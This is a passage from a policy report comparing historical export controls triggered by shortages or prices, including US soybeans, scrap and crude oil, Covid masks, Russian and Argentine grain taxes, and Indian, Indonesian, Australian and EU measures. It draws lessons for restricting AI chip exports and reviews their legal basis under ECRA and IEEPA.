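Cutting existing contracts also produced arbitrary gains and losses. An exporter who had bought beans in January at $4.49 no longer had to deliver half of the beans still owed on a foreign order, and could resell them at home in July for $8.60. Exporters who had bought in early June, near the peak, lost money. GAO thought traders had probably profited overall, because most of the contracts predated June, but nobody had investigated.

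Foreign buyers threatened to sue. The government denied liability, and by February 1974 nobody had sued it, though some exporters were in litigation over the broken contracts. A chip control that cut existing orders would raise the same question of who keeps the gain, because it might let a seller such as Nvidia resell the chips to an American buyer for more than the foreign customer had agreed to pay.

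### Japan and Brazil

Japan bought 88 percent of its imported soybeans from the United States in 1973 and used them in tofu, miso and soy sauce as well as animal feed. A week before the ban, the agriculture secretary told the American ambassador to Japan that export licensing was "only in the thinking stage". The State Department learned of the decision just before the public did, so it could not warn foreign governments or advise on how they would react.

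Japan then looked for other suppliers. *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US International Trade Commission, noted that Japanese money helped finance the growth of Brazil's crushing industry, which turns soybeans into meal and oil. Popular accounts often go further and credit the embargo with creating Brazil's soybean industry. Popula, for instance, links Japanese investment to a rise in Brazilian output from about 5 million tons in 1973 to 15 million in 1983.

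But Brazil already had a soybean industry that grew 5 million tons. Its exports had been increasing before the embargo, and in 1974 GAO already described it as America's main competitor in soybeans. Soybean prices tripled, which would have encouraged Brazilian farmers to plant more even if the United States had never restricted exports. Popula itself doubts that the United States could have remained the world's only supplier.

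Japan's purchases also count against the claim. According to Lipovsky and colleagues, Japan imported 185,000 tons of soybeans from Brazil in 1973 and none in 1982. The American share of its soybean imports rose from 88 to 97 percent over the same period. Brazil did gain a large share of Japan's soybean meal imports, but Japan bought little meal.

The United States' share of world exports of soybeans and soybean products did fall, from 80 percent in 1973/74 to 61 percent in 1982/83, even though its own exports rose from 24.7 million tons to more than 38 million. Other countries' exports must have roughly quadrupled, from about 6 million tons to 24 million. The embargo probably contributed by making buyers and investors look elsewhere, but these figures can't separate its effect from those of high prices, cheap Brazilian land and a second American embargo, which President Carter imposed on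 the Soviet Union in 1980 for foreign policy reasons.

The exporters and farm groups that the trade commission surveyed thought the 1980 embargo had done more damage than the 1973 one. It lasted longer, affected more grain and came when American supplies were plentiful. But foreign buyers also disliked shortage clauses. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a new grain deal in 1983, Soviet negotiators insisted on dropping a clause that had let the United States stop sales when supplies were short. A foreign data centre company might make the same demand of a chip supplier, or ask for a lower price in return for accepting the risk.

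The United States sometimes kept its customers after briefly restricting exports. In 1974 and 1975, the government asked grain companies to hold back sales to the Soviet Union and Poland, without using its legal power to control exports. In October 1974, President Ford asked two companies to give up contracts for 2.3 million tons of corn and 0.9 million tons of wheat. The American share of world grain exports fell from 54 to 50 percent that season, then rose to 57 percent the next.

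### Scrap metal

On 2 July 1973, Commerce also restricted exports of iron and steel scrap, which steelmakers melt down to make new steel. This control lasted longer than the one on soybeans but achieved less. Commerce had begun collecting reports of export orders in May, which gave exporters almost six weeks' warning, and they used that time to take firm orders. Commerce then licensed shipments of 500 tons or more only if the exporter had accepted the order by 1 July. Smaller shipments were exempt from this deadline, so they multiplied until Commerce closed the loophole in September.

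The price of a standard grade of scrap rose from $55 a ton in June 1973 to about $142 in April 1974, although Commerce had by then replaced the first system with a quota of 2.1 million tons a quarter. Demand for steel was strong, so the price might have risen further without the controls.

It was also unclear whether there was a shortage. Steelmakers said they couldn't find enough scrap of the right quality. Scrap dealers replied that there was plenty for anyone willing to pay the going price, and that the steelmakers really wanted price controls. GAO could not determine who was right because nobody knew how much old scrap the country had.

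### The short-supply law

The Commerce Department imposed the 1973 controls under a 1969 law that allowed it to prevent an "excessive drain of scarce materials" and reduce the inflationary effect of "abnormal foreign demand". It interpreted the law as requiring all three of a domestic shortage, serious inflation and abnormal foreign demand. In June 1973 the administration asked Congress for the power to restrict exports because of inflation alone.

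Congress's *Export Administration Amendments of 1974* removed the word "abnormal", so that ordinary foreign demand could justify a control if it drained scarce supplies and raised prices. This was a much smaller change than Congress could have made by giving the President something close to a price trigger, though without a stated price. The amendments also allowed the government to charge fees for export licences and let exporters petition for relief from unusual hardship, which did not include missing the chance to sell at a higher price.

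The Export Administration Act of 1979, since replaced by ECRA, kept this approach and added detailed procedures, some of which Congress rewrote in 1985. The later text, U.S. Code's *Short supply controls* (2015), is a useful, detailed example of how to make export controls depend on supply.

#### Monitoring and petitions

The commerce secretary had to monitor exports and export contracts when their volume might raise domestic prices or cause a shortage that seriously harmed the economy or any part of it. Monitoring had to start early enough to gather the data needed to decide on controls. In 1973, by contrast, the government had started counting soybean orders two weeks before it banned exports. The Commerce Department would publish weekly or monthly totals but keep each company's information confidential.

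Industries that processed recyclable metal could petition for monitoring or controls. The secretary then had to decide whether:

- exports had increased significantly in relation to domestic supply and demand;
- the domestic price had risen significantly, or there was a domestic shortage;
- exports were as important as any other cause of the price rise or shortage;
- the price rise or shortage had significantly harmed, or might harm, the economy or an industry; and
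- monitoring or controls were necessary to carry out the law's short-supply policy.

The third finding makes a control harder to justify than the January 2026 chip rule or the GAIN AI Act does. It required exports to be at least as important as any other cause of the shortage. AI chip exports to China would probably not have met this standard in late 2026, because they were small compared with Nvidia's unmet demand.

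The law also set a deadline for each step. The last column of the table shows when each deadline would have fallen if soybeans had been covered and someone had petitioned on 13 June 1973, the day Nixon announced the reporting system.

| Step | Days allowed | Deadline in the soybean example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish notice of the petition | 15 | 28 June |
| Receive public comments | 30 | 28 July |
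| Decide whether to impose controls | 45 | 11 September |
| Publish proposed rules | 15 | 26 September |
| Publish final rules | 30 | 26 October |

The process could take 135 days, or 150 if someone asked for a public hearing. On that schedule, the final rule in the soybean example could have come more than three weeks after the actual controls ended. The law therefore allowed temporary controls on metal when waiting would cause irreparable harm. The secretary could also act without a petition, but had to publish the same findings.

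#### Farm goods and existing contracts

The secretary of agriculture had to approve controls on farm goods, and could not approve them on short-supply grounds while supply exceeded domestic needs. The President had to tell Congress the reasons for the control and how long it would last, which could be no more than one year. The control lapsed unless Congress passed a resolution approving it within 60 days, not counting its longer recesses.

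Until 1985, an export control continued unless Congress passed a resolution against it within 30 days. Congress then reversed that default, which made it much harder for a temporary control to continue just because Congress did not act. Under the new rule, the 1973 soybean controls might have needed a vote to last their full 96 days.

The 1985 changes also protected export contracts for farm, forest and fishery products signed before a control began. In 1973, this rule would have prevented the broken contracts, but it would also have removed most of the benefit, because the 33 million bushels kept at home all came from existing contracts. A control on AI chips that spared existing orders would have the same problem. Buyers order chips so far ahead that the control might have little effect on shipments for half a year or more.

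Under the same law, the President could allow certain exports of Alaskan oil only under contracts that could end if American oil supplies were "interrupted, threatened, or diminished", so buyers would know about the risk before they signed. The President also had to find that the exports would lower costs for American refiners within three months, and that at least 75 percent of the savings would reach wholesale and retail prices. Congress then had to approve.

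### The crude oil ban, 1975–2015

In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo and while the government controlled domestic oil prices, Congress required the President to ban most crude oil exports. The ban had no end date and lasted forty years. For most of that time it had little effect, because American production was falling and imports were rising.

Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale. Production rose by nearly 80 percent between January 2010 and April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113*. For most of 2011 and 2012, American crude sold for at least $10 a barrel less than Brent, the main international benchmark. The gap reached $30 in 2011.

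The ban was only partly responsible for this gap. The Congressional Research Service mainly blamed the sudden growth of production in new places and a lack of pipelines to carry the oil to refineries. The ban contributed by blocking exports that could have narrowed the gap. Exporting a barrel cost about $6 to $8, so without the ban, traders who could get oil to a port would have had a reason to export whenever the gap was larger than that.

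Congress repealed the ban in December 2015. The gap was $1 or less in early 2016, but exports are very unlikely to have closed it, because in the first two months companies shipped only about 27,000 barrels a day to countries the ban had covered, out of production of 9.3 million.

Motorists gained little from cheap crude. The ban did not cover petrol or diesel, so refiners could buy crude at the lower American price and sell fuel at the world price. Many independent refiners opposed repeal for this reason. In 2014 Congress's auditors reviewed several forecasts, which suggested that repeal would raise the price of American crude by about $2 to $8 a barrel but lower the price of petrol and other fuels by 1.5 to 13 cents a gallon, because American exports would lower the world oil price. The forecasts came from models, and oil companies had paid for some of the studies, but they all implied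 that a lower price for a raw material may not reach the final customer. Similarly, a cloud company could buy chips cheaply at home, rent them out at world prices and keep the difference.

### The safety clause of 2015

When Congress repealed the ban, it let the President restrict crude exports again for up to one year in certain cases. The U.S. Code's *Oil exports, safety valve, and maritime security* (2018) allows this in a national emergency, as part of sanctions, or if the commerce secretary finds that exports have caused lasting shortages or kept oil prices "significantly above world market levels". In the last case, the secretary must also find that the shortage or price increase has caused, or is likely to cause, lasting harm to American employment.

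The Congressional Research Service described all these restrictions as renewable. But the text expressly allows renewal only for restrictions based on a national emergency. It doesn't say whether the secretary could make a new finding after a year and start again.

The clause includes a price test that gives no figure and is very hard to meet. Companies normally export oil when they can get more for it abroad, so exports can raise the American price towards the world price. But if the American price went well above the world price, companies would have a reason to stop exporting and start importing. A large rise in the world price would not meet the test either, however much it hurt American drivers. A chip trigger that compared American and foreign prices would have the same problem, and might never operate in a worldwide shortage, when both prices rise together.

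No president appears to have used the clause. The oil crisis of 2026 was an obvious occasion to consider it. The crisis followed trouble in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil. *'All hands on deck'* (Lefebvre and Bikales, 2026) reported that export controls were not under consideration in August, though oil executives were worried enough to lobby against them. By late September, President Trump was considering limits on diesel exports, according to *Trump floats diesel export ban despite past attacks on Biden energy policy* (Egan, 2026). The clause covers only crude oil, so a diesel ban would need a different legal basis.

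Critics again doubted that drivers would benefit. Atlantic Council's *A US oil export ban could raise pump prices* (2026) warned in June that a ban on oil exports might raise pump prices instead of lowering them. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump is eyeing an export ban on U.S. diesel* said that a ban on diesel exports could push American petrol prices sharply higher. Refineries make petrol and diesel from the same crude, so if they can't sell all their diesel, they may process less crude and produce less petrol.

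### Masks and gloves in 2020

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, hospitals ran short of protective equipment. On 7 April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) restricted exports of respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves for about four months. It used the Defense Production Act instead of the ordinary export-control system. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the government direct scarce goods to urgent needs.

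Customs officers held a shipment at the border while FEMA decided whether to release it, return it for sale in the United States or buy it for the government. Exporters did not apply for a licence in advance. FEMA weighed domestic need against the effect on supply chains, humanitarian concerns and relations with other countries. It soon exempted several kinds of shipment, including those to Canada and Mexico.

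One FEMA exemption resembles the volume cap on H200 exports. A manufacturer could keep supplying its regular foreign customers if it had sold at least 80 percent of its American output of the product at home over the previous 12 months, so its exports could be no more than a quarter of its domestic sales. Unlike the chip rule, the exemption counted only recent sales, so a manufacturer that began selling a larger share abroad could lose it.

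A few days before the rule, the mask maker 3M had warned that stopping its exports could leave Americans with fewer masks, because other countries might retaliate. The United States also imported masks, just as American chip companies rely on foreign factories.

FEMA extended the restrictions twice, first to the end of 2020 and then to 30 June 2021, when they lapsed after almost fifteen months instead of the planned four. But the expiry dates made officials review which goods were still scarce. In August 2020 FEMA removed some types of respirator from the list and added surgical gowns, and in December, as vaccinations began, it added syringes and needles.

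## How have price and shortage triggers worked in other countries?

Russia has used a true price trigger for grain exports since 2021, and Argentina tried one for four months in 2008. Both formulas responded to prices automatically, but both governments soon rewrote them. India, Indonesia, Australia and the European Union instead let officials decide when supply was too short. Their restrictions could start almost overnight, and several lasted longer than first announced.

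### Russia's floating grain duty

Before the duty, Russia exported about 44 percent of its wheat. When world grain prices rose, the government wanted to stop domestic prices from following them. It taxed wheat exports at a fixed rate from February 2021, then switched on 2 June to a rate that the agriculture ministry recalculates every week. Светлов, Терновский and colleagues (2022), in *Оценка последствий использования внешнеторговых инструментов регулирования внутреннего рынка сельскохозяйственной продукции в России*, give the formula:

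duty per tonne = 0.7 × (indicative price − base price)

The indicative price is an average of recent export prices. The base price for wheat was originally $200 a tonne, and exporters pay nothing if the indicative price is below the base. The government promised to return the money it collected from exporters to farmers as subsidies.

*Russian wheat export tax passes $80/mt for December 1-7* (Belikova, 2021) gives an indicative price of $315.50 a tonne for the week of 1–7 December 2021. This was $115.50 above the base, and 70 percent of the difference is $80.85. The ministry set the duty at $80.80. Exporters were asking about $340, so a sale at that price left them $259.20 after the duty. The index lagged behind the market, and at an index of $340 the duty would have been $98.

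The ministry published each rate on a Friday, and exporters paid it from the following Wednesday. A formula set the rate, so nobody had to decide whether Russia was short of wheat. The formula also softened changes in the world price, because a $10 rise added $7 to the duty and left the exporter $3. The duty aimed both to lower the domestic price and to weaken its link to world prices. Götz, Djuric and Glauben (2014) measure these two effects of export controls separately in *Price Damping and Price Insulating Effects of Wheat Export Restrictions*.

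#### Changes to the formula

The government kept the 70 percent rate but added higher rates for prices above $375 and $400. In late 2021 the exchange that publishes the price index stopped counting contracts that exporters had already carried out. Bloomberg's *Russia Grain Index Change Will Make Duty More Reactive* quoted a consultant who expected the change to make the duty follow prices more closely, up and down. By mid-2022 the ministry was averaging prices over 60 days instead of seven, which made the duty slower to react.

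In July 2022 the government switched the formula from dollars to roubles and set the base at 15,000 roubles. S&P Global (2022) reported that the duty fell from about 36 percent of the average export price to about 22 percent. The government raised the base to 17,000 roubles in 2023 and 18,000 in 2024. On 7 December 2026 it announced a rise to 19,000, according to ПРАЙМ's *Правительство повысило базовые цены на зерно для расчета пошлин за пределы ЕАЭС* (2026).

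The switch to roubles made the duty depend heavily on the exchange rate. In one week of April 2025, the duty fell by 17 percent although the indicative price barely moved, from $248.10 to $247.40, according to Interfax's *Export duty on Russian wheat to drop 17.1%* (2025). The published figures imply that the rouble had strengthened from about 85 to the dollar to 83. Between January and May, the duty fell by almost two thirds, from 4,697 roubles to 1,755, even though the indicative price rose from $240 to $250, according to figures in Reuters' *Russia's projected fall in 2025 grain export revenues highlights problems in agriculture* (2025).

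Alongside the formula, the government set a quota on exports in the first half of each year. BOFIT (2025), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, put the wheat quota for spring 2025 at just under 11 million tonnes, down from 29 million a year earlier. Traders knew when a quota would start, so they could ship beforehand. S&P Global described such a rush in early 2021.

#### Prices, farmers and harvests

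Svetlov's group, cited above under its Russian name, estimated that between June and December 2021 the wheat duty raised 67.5 billion roubles for the government, saved domestic buyers 86.6 billion, and cost producers the sum of the two, 154.1 billion. These figures assume that the duty lowered the domestic price by its full amount. If exporters absorbed part of it, producers' losses and buyers' savings were both smaller.

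A later study in the journal *Economic Policy*, summarised in UkrAgroConsult's *Export duties on wheat in Russia have lost their effectiveness*, took account of the wholesalers between farmers and foreign buyers. It estimated that farmers lost about 200 billion roubles over 2021–2024 and that exporters' margins fell by nearly 370 billion. It also estimated that the duty at first kept domestic prices 10 to 25 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. This benefit then faded as harvests, exports and stocks shrank.

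The subsidies compensated farmers for little of this. According to the same study, the government collected 687 billion roubles in wheat duties over the four years and paid out about 40 billion in direct subsidies, less than 6 percent of that amount. The head of the consultancy IKAR told Reuters that farmers got back no more than a tenth.

These estimates depend on a model of what prices would have been without the duty. *Wheat export restrictions and domestic market effects in Russia and Ukraine* examines export controls during an earlier crisis, in 2007–08, by comparing both countries with Germany and the United States, which left exports alone. The usual relationship between domestic and world prices broke down only in Russia and Ukraine. The controls pushed farmers' prices below their normal level, but they also made domestic markets less stable. Both effects were stronger and lasted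 longer in Ukraine, which used a quota, than in Russia, which used a tax. With only two countries, the difference may have had other causes, but it gives some reason to prefer a tax.

Russia's winter wheat area has since fallen by about 10 percent, from a peak of 17.8 million hectares in December 2021 to 16.1 million four years later, according to Sizov Report's *SovEcon*, which blames the duty. High interest rates, low world prices, and more expensive fuel and fertiliser also hurt farmers in these years, so the duty probably explains only part of the decline.

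#### Grain through Kazakhstan

The duty doesn't apply to exports to Russia's customs union partners, including Kazakhstan. A trader could therefore send wheat to Kazakhstan duty-free, obtain papers giving its origin as Kazakh, and sell it farther south. Kun.uz's *Kazakhstan prevents illegal transportation of Russian wheat into Uzbekistan via its territory* (2023) reported that Kazakh investigators had found a scheme of this kind that moved 26,000 tonnes in 2021 and 2022. At the rate of early December 2021, the duty on that much wheat would have been about $2.1 million, though the investigators' complaint was about unpaid transport charges.

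Undeclared grain remains a problem at the border between Russia and Kazakhstan. An analyst told The Times of Central Asia that a truck declared as carrying 18 tonnes may hold as much as 40 (*Kazakhstan Wheat Ban Raises Risk of Renewed Trade Spat With Russia*, 2026). Kazakhstan banned most wheat imports for six months from July 2026, partly to protect its own farmers from cheap Russian wheat. A duty that lowers the price of wheat in Russia makes selling it to Kazakhstan more attractive, even when the trade is legal.

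#### The suspension of 2026

In the summer of 2026, attacks on shipping in the Black Sea stopped most Russian grain exports. Popova and Bryanski report in *Russian farmers, markets sceptical on state measures to rescue grain exports* that ports there and on the Sea of Azov had handled up to 70 percent of the total, so grain piled up at home and domestic prices fell. A tax meant to discourage exports made no sense during this glut, but Russia calculated the tax from export prices, not domestic stocks, so exporters could still owe it if foreign buyers were paying well.

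In late August the government was already planning to scrap the duty, and in late September it did so until the end of the year (Xinhua's *Russia zeroes out grain export tariffs through late 2026* (2026)). This took about a month, even though the duty rate changed every week. The formula still exists on paper. In December a deputy prime minister said that it would give a zero duty in January anyway if prices stayed the same, according to Коммерсантъ's *Патрушев допустил сохранение нулевых экспортных пошлин на пшеницу в 2027 году* (2026).

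### Argentina's sliding export tax

In March 2008, Argentina's economy ministry issued Resolution 125, which replaced fixed tax rates on grain exports with rates that rose with the world price. The government wanted more revenue from a boom in soybeans and hoped that farmers would plant more wheat and corn, which would lower food prices at home. The economy minister imposed the new rates without a vote in Congress.

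The tax worked like an income tax with brackets. The resolution, published on InfoLEG, the government's legal database, set a basic amount, a marginal rate and a cut-off price for each bracket. When soybeans sold for between $500 and $600 a tonne, the exporter paid $215 a tonne plus 81 percent of the price above $500. At $520 the tax was about $231, or 44 percent of the price. Above $600 the marginal rate was 95 percent, so if the price rose from $600 to $700, the seller kept $5 of the increase.

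Argentina's formula was therefore much harsher than Russia's at high prices, and came close to setting a maximum price for farmers. In response, farmers blocked roads and held back their crops, which caused food shortages in the cities (Los Angeles Times, *Argentina ends farm tax hike*), even though the tax was meant partly to make food cheaper.

The government kept adjusting the scheme. Ministerio de Economía y Producción's *Resolución 182/2008* (2008) lists an amendment three days after the original resolution, two additions in April and a replacement at the end of May. The replacement, Ministerio de Economía y Producción's *Resolución 64/2008* (2008), set new duties for different export prices after the original scale had lasted less than twelve weeks.

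The president then asked Congress to approve the tax. The Senate split 36 to 36 in July, and the vice president broke the tie by voting against the government's bill (Los Angeles Times, *Argentina's Senate votes against hike in farm tariffs*). The government returned to fixed rates the next day, including 35 percent on soybeans (eFeedLink, *Argentina revokes grain tax after Senate rejection*, 2008). Lagos, in *La aritmética de las retenciones móviles*, dates the episode from 12 March to 21 July, when the official gazette published the decree ending it.

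Farmers had won, but soybean prices soon fell by about half. At $300 a tonne, the sliding scale they had opposed would have taken about 28 percent, less than the fixed rate that replaced it. *A doce años la presión impositiva sobre la soja*, a 2020 article on the farming website Bichos de Campo, calculated that the scale would have taken 30.2 percent at $320, again less than farmers were actually paying. The fixed tax on soybeans was still 33 percent until President Milei cut it to 26 percent in July 2025, as S&P Global reported.

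The tax did not last long enough for anyone to measure its effect on planting. But soybeans keep well, and farmers stored them to avoid selling. All About Feed's *Taxes hamper soybean export in Argentina* put farmers' stocks after the dispute at about 10 million tonnes, compared with the usual 3 million. By then farmers were also waiting for prices to recover, so the tax was not the only reason stocks were high.

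### India's onions and rice

India restricts food exports without using a formula. Ministers watch food prices, and the trade directorate issues a notice that usually takes effect at once. One of its tools is a minimum export price, below which nobody may sell abroad. A minimum well above what foreign buyers will pay is effectively an export ban.

Onions are a staple in India, and governments there have feared high onion prices at election time for decades. In August 2023 India put a 40 percent duty on onion exports, and traders in the main growing region stopped their auctions in protest. In October the government added a minimum export price of $800 a tonne, to last until the end of December. Before the minimum price expired, the government banned exports until 31 March 2024, and in March it extended the ban indefinitely.

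The government lifted the ban in early May, days before several onion-growing districts voted in the general election. But it kept the 40 percent duty and set a new minimum price of $550. It removed the minimum and halved the duty that September, and ended the duty in April 2025. The restrictions had begun as a temporary measure and lasted about nineteen months.

Wholesale onion prices in Maharashtra, the main producing state, roughly halved in the weeks after the December ban. A new crop was reaching the market at the same time, so the ban probably caused only part of the fall. Farmers had to sell at these low prices because their crop was perishable.

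India's rice ban had less effect on prices. India supplied about 40 percent of the world's rice exports when it banned shipments of ordinary white rice in July 2023, after retail prices had risen by more than 11 percent in a year. Domestic prices were still rising by more than 10 percent a year in early 2024. They might have risen faster without the ban, but a simple before-and-after comparison doesn't show a benefit. India lifted the ban after fourteen months, when the government's stocks were far above its required reserve.

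Exporters also evaded the rice ban, which did not cover parboiled or basmati rice. Within about five weeks, the commerce ministry said it had credible reports of traders shipping white rice under those names. It set a minimum export price of $1,200 a tonne for basmati, since ordinary rice would rarely sell for that much. Honest exporters of cheaper basmati lost sales too, and the ministry lowered the minimum to $950 in October.

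India's wheat controls lasted even longer. The government banned exports in May 2022, and an OECD survey still lists a prohibition, a quota and a licensing requirement for January 2024 to June 2025.

### Indonesia's coal

Indonesia requires coal producers to sell 25 percent of their output at home. In 2018 it also capped the price that power stations pay at $70 a tonne. The cap mattered little while world prices were low, but in November 2021 the government's benchmark price reached about $215, so a producer gave up about $145 on every tonne it sold to a power station.

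On 31 December the energy ministry banned all coal exports for January, after the state electricity company warned that about twenty power stations might have to shut down. The ministry said producers had delivered only 35,000 of the 5.1 million tonnes it had assigned to them. The trigger was the amount of coal at power stations, and the government acted on it within a day or so.

The government also relaxed the ban quickly. Officials began releasing loaded ships in the second week of January, and on 20 January they let 139 companies that had met their obligations resume exports. The general ban ended at the end of January, although companies that had not supplied the home market still faced restrictions. Power stations had rebuilt their stocks by then. This was the clearest success of the six cases in moving a scarce good to domestic buyers, but the government had helped cause the shortage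 by capping the price.

Indonesian coal production still rose, from 614 million tonnes in 2021 to 687 million in 2022 and 775 million in 2023. World prices were exceptionally high after Russia invaded Ukraine, which would have outweighed any deterrent effect of losing one month of exports.

### Australia's gas

Australia began exporting liquefied gas from its east coast in 2015, and domestic buyers soon had to compete with Asian ones. In July 2017 the government gave the resources minister the power to restrict exports if official forecasts showed a shortage in the coming year. The restrictions would apply to exporters that took more gas out of the domestic market than they put into it.

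No minister had restricted exports under this power by the end of 2025. Instead, three exporters signed an agreement with the government in October 2017, later renewed, to offer uncontracted gas to Australian buyers before selling it abroad. The effect resembled the right of first refusal in the GAIN AI Act. Prices offered to industrial buyers fell from their early 2017 peak, but other factors also pushed them down, so it is hard to say how much the threat of export restrictions achieved.

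During the 2022 crisis, gas prices soared in the southern winter, but the minister could restrict exports only from the following January. In 2023 the government therefore let the minister decide every quarter instead of every year. It also extended the mechanism, originally due to expire after about five years, until 2030.

In December 2022 the government also capped the price of gas at 12 Australian dollars a gigajoule. Senex Energy suspended a planned expansion worth about a billion dollars and resumed it only in 2024. Senex objected to the price cap, not the export mechanism, but companies deciding whether to drill had to consider both.

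In December 2025 the Australian government announced that, from 2027, exporters will have to reserve between 15 and 25 percent of their gas for the domestic market. Because the share is permanent, the government won't have to forecast or declare a shortage to apply it. Western Australia has had a similar policy since 2006, and its gas stayed much cheaper than the east coast's in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because no pipeline connects the two markets and the west has large, cheap fields.

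### Europe's vaccines

In January 2021 AstraZeneca told the European Union that it would deliver far fewer Covid-19 vaccines than expected. About a week later, the European Commission required companies with EU supply contracts to get permission before exporting doses. The country where a company made the vaccine decided, following the Commission's opinion, based on whether the export threatened deliveries the company had promised to the EU.

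This made the trigger unusually precise, because officials could compare doses delivered with doses promised without estimating how many vaccines Europe needed. In March the Commission added broader tests that let officials also consider whether the destination restricted its own exports and whether it had vaccinated more of its people than the EU had.

The EU rarely refused export requests. By 24 March it had approved 380, for about 43 million doses, and turned down one, a shipment of some 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from Italy to Australia. By October companies had exported more than a billion doses from the EU. The system may have discouraged some companies from applying, but it can't have freed many doses directly. It was probably more useful as a threat in the dispute with AstraZeneca. Officials also learned from it where the vaccines were going.

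The first regulation was due to expire at the end of March 2021. The Commission extended the system to June, then September, then December. By then vaccines were plentiful, and the Commission let the system lapse and replaced it with monitoring.

### Comparing the cases

| Restriction | Trigger | Who decided | Time to act | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian grain duty | Export price above a base | Ministry, by formula | Days | Zero rate since September 2026; formula kept |
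| Argentine export tax | Official export price | Ministry, by formula | Changed with the price | Abolished after four months |
| Indian onion and rice bans | Food prices and stocks | Ministers | Immediate | Five months for the onion ban, fourteen for rice |
| Indonesian coal ban | Stocks at power stations | Energy ministry | About a day | One month, as planned |
| Australian gas mechanism | Forecast shortage | Resources minister | Up to a year, later a quarter | Extended to 2030 |
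| EU vaccine authorisation | Missed contract deliveries | Member states and Commission | About a week | Eleven months instead of two |

Neither government that used a formula kept it unchanged. Argentina's formula set duties so high when prices rose that it could not survive politically. Russia's was milder and lasted, but the government changed the currency, the base and the averaging period, and added a quota whenever it wanted tighter control. Exporters could calculate next week's duty from the index, but not next year's. A formula for chips would give companies the same limited certainty unless the law made it hard to change.

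Expiry dates did not guarantee an early end either. The EU extended its vaccine controls three times, the United States also extended its mask controls, and India replaced its onion ban with other restrictions. Indonesia's ban ended on time, but officials could check whether it had achieved its narrow purpose by counting coal, and it was costing exporters a lot of money every day. Still, the EU had to justify each extension, whereas India's rice ban could continue until ministers chose to end it.

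The evidence on investment is mixed. Russian farmers planted less wheat after years of lower prices, but Indonesian mines expanded after a one-month ban because coal was so profitable. In Australia, the price cap seems to have delayed at least one project. How long a restriction reduces producers' earnings probably matters more than whether one exists, but these comparisons don't separate the effect of the restrictions from other changes.

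Restricting exports of AI chips could harm producers less than restricting exports of wheat, because Nvidia could sell the chips it kept at home to American buyers who are already waiting. Russia already had all the bread it needed, and Светлов and colleagues doubted that its people and livestock could use much of the wheat kept at home.

Timing is a greater problem with chips. Many thousands of farms harvest wheat every year and can change crops between seasons, but a chip or memory factory takes years to build, and only a handful of companies could build one. Gas fields take just as long to develop, but gas held back today will be as useful in ten years. An AI chip loses much of its value when the next generation arrives, often within a year or two. A restriction that lasted as long as India's rice ban could cover most of the period when a chip sells best.

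Short chip generations would also complicate a price formula. Russia had to change its base price for wheat four times, counting the switch to roubles, even though a tonne of wheat in 2026 is much the same as a tonne in 2021. The H200 and the B300 are different products with different prices, so officials would need a new base price for each generation, and the chipmaker's choice of what to launch would affect the formula's result.

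## Do American law and world trade rules allow it?

If American officials could refuse a chip export on security grounds, the law lets them approve it with supply conditions instead. It gives them no clear power to restrict exports just because chips are scarce or expensive at home, and the Constitution forbids export taxes like the one Russia puts on grain. World trade rules allow temporary export restrictions during a critical shortage. The present chip shortage probably wouldn't qualify, but the United States could stop a ruling against it from becoming binding.

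### The purpose that Congress removed

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* listed protection from scarcity and inflation as a purpose of export controls, alongside national security and foreign policy. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) repealed most of that act in 2018. ECRA's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, repeats the security and foreign policy purposes almost word for word but omits scarcity and inflation. Under that statement, officials may use their authority "only in furtherance of" the objectives it lists. A rule that blocked chip sales to a Canadian university only because Americans faced shortages or high prices would therefore not fall under any of the stated purposes.

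ECRA could still indirectly support a supply rule, because Congress wrote in it that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security used similar reasoning in January 2026, when it called its rule necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". It also wrote that exports should not take up foundry capacity in a way that harmed national security. On this view, a chip shortage at home is a security problem because it slows American AI companies. But Congress also wrote in ECRA that technological leadership depends on American companies being competitive in global markets, and an exporter could cite that against a restriction.

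ECRA also contains a narrow supply condition, which requires officials to refuse an export that would significantly harm the defence industrial base. Such harm includes making an item less available if the Defense Department or another agency is likely to buy it for national security. A shortage of servers for hospitals or startups would not count. The item must also be "produced in the United States", but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

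The January rule is easier to defend legally than a general shortage control would be, because BIS already had security reasons to refuse H200 sales to China. BIS relaxed that policy for exporters who accept certain conditions. An exporter who persuaded a court to strike down the supply conditions might also lose the relaxation, so it has little reason to sue. A new control on sales to friendly countries would be much easier to challenge, since the shortage would be its only justification.

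Existing contracts would give buyers little protection. Under ECRA, the President must apply controls even if a purchase order or other contract requires the export. The 1985 rule that protected farm contracts has no equivalent for chips.

### Limited review by the courts

ECRA exempts BIS's actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. BIS can therefore skip public comment, and the usual law on challenging agencies in court does not apply. The 1979 act contained a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called that exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, but Congress included one in ECRA.

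Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, explains that courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency has violated a clear and specific prohibition in its statute. Two earlier cases against BIS failed because the plaintiffs could not point to such a prohibition. A company challenging a control based purely on domestic shortage could cite the statute's words "only in furtherance of", but that phrase is less specific than a ban on charging fees, for example. Courts might therefore leave in place a control that goes beyond the statute's purposes.

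### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", largely from abroad, to American security, foreign policy or the economy. Because a threat to the economy qualifies, IEEPA could cover a shortage more easily than the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) does. The President would still have to explain why ordinary foreign demand for chips, or a shortage of Korean memory chips, was an extraordinary threat.

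Presidents have relied on IEEPA for export controls before. After the 1979 act lapsed in August 2001, they used a declared emergency to keep the licensing system going (Congressional Research Service, 2018). An emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it, but renewal can become routine. BIS still listed the 2001 emergency order among its authorities in January 2026.

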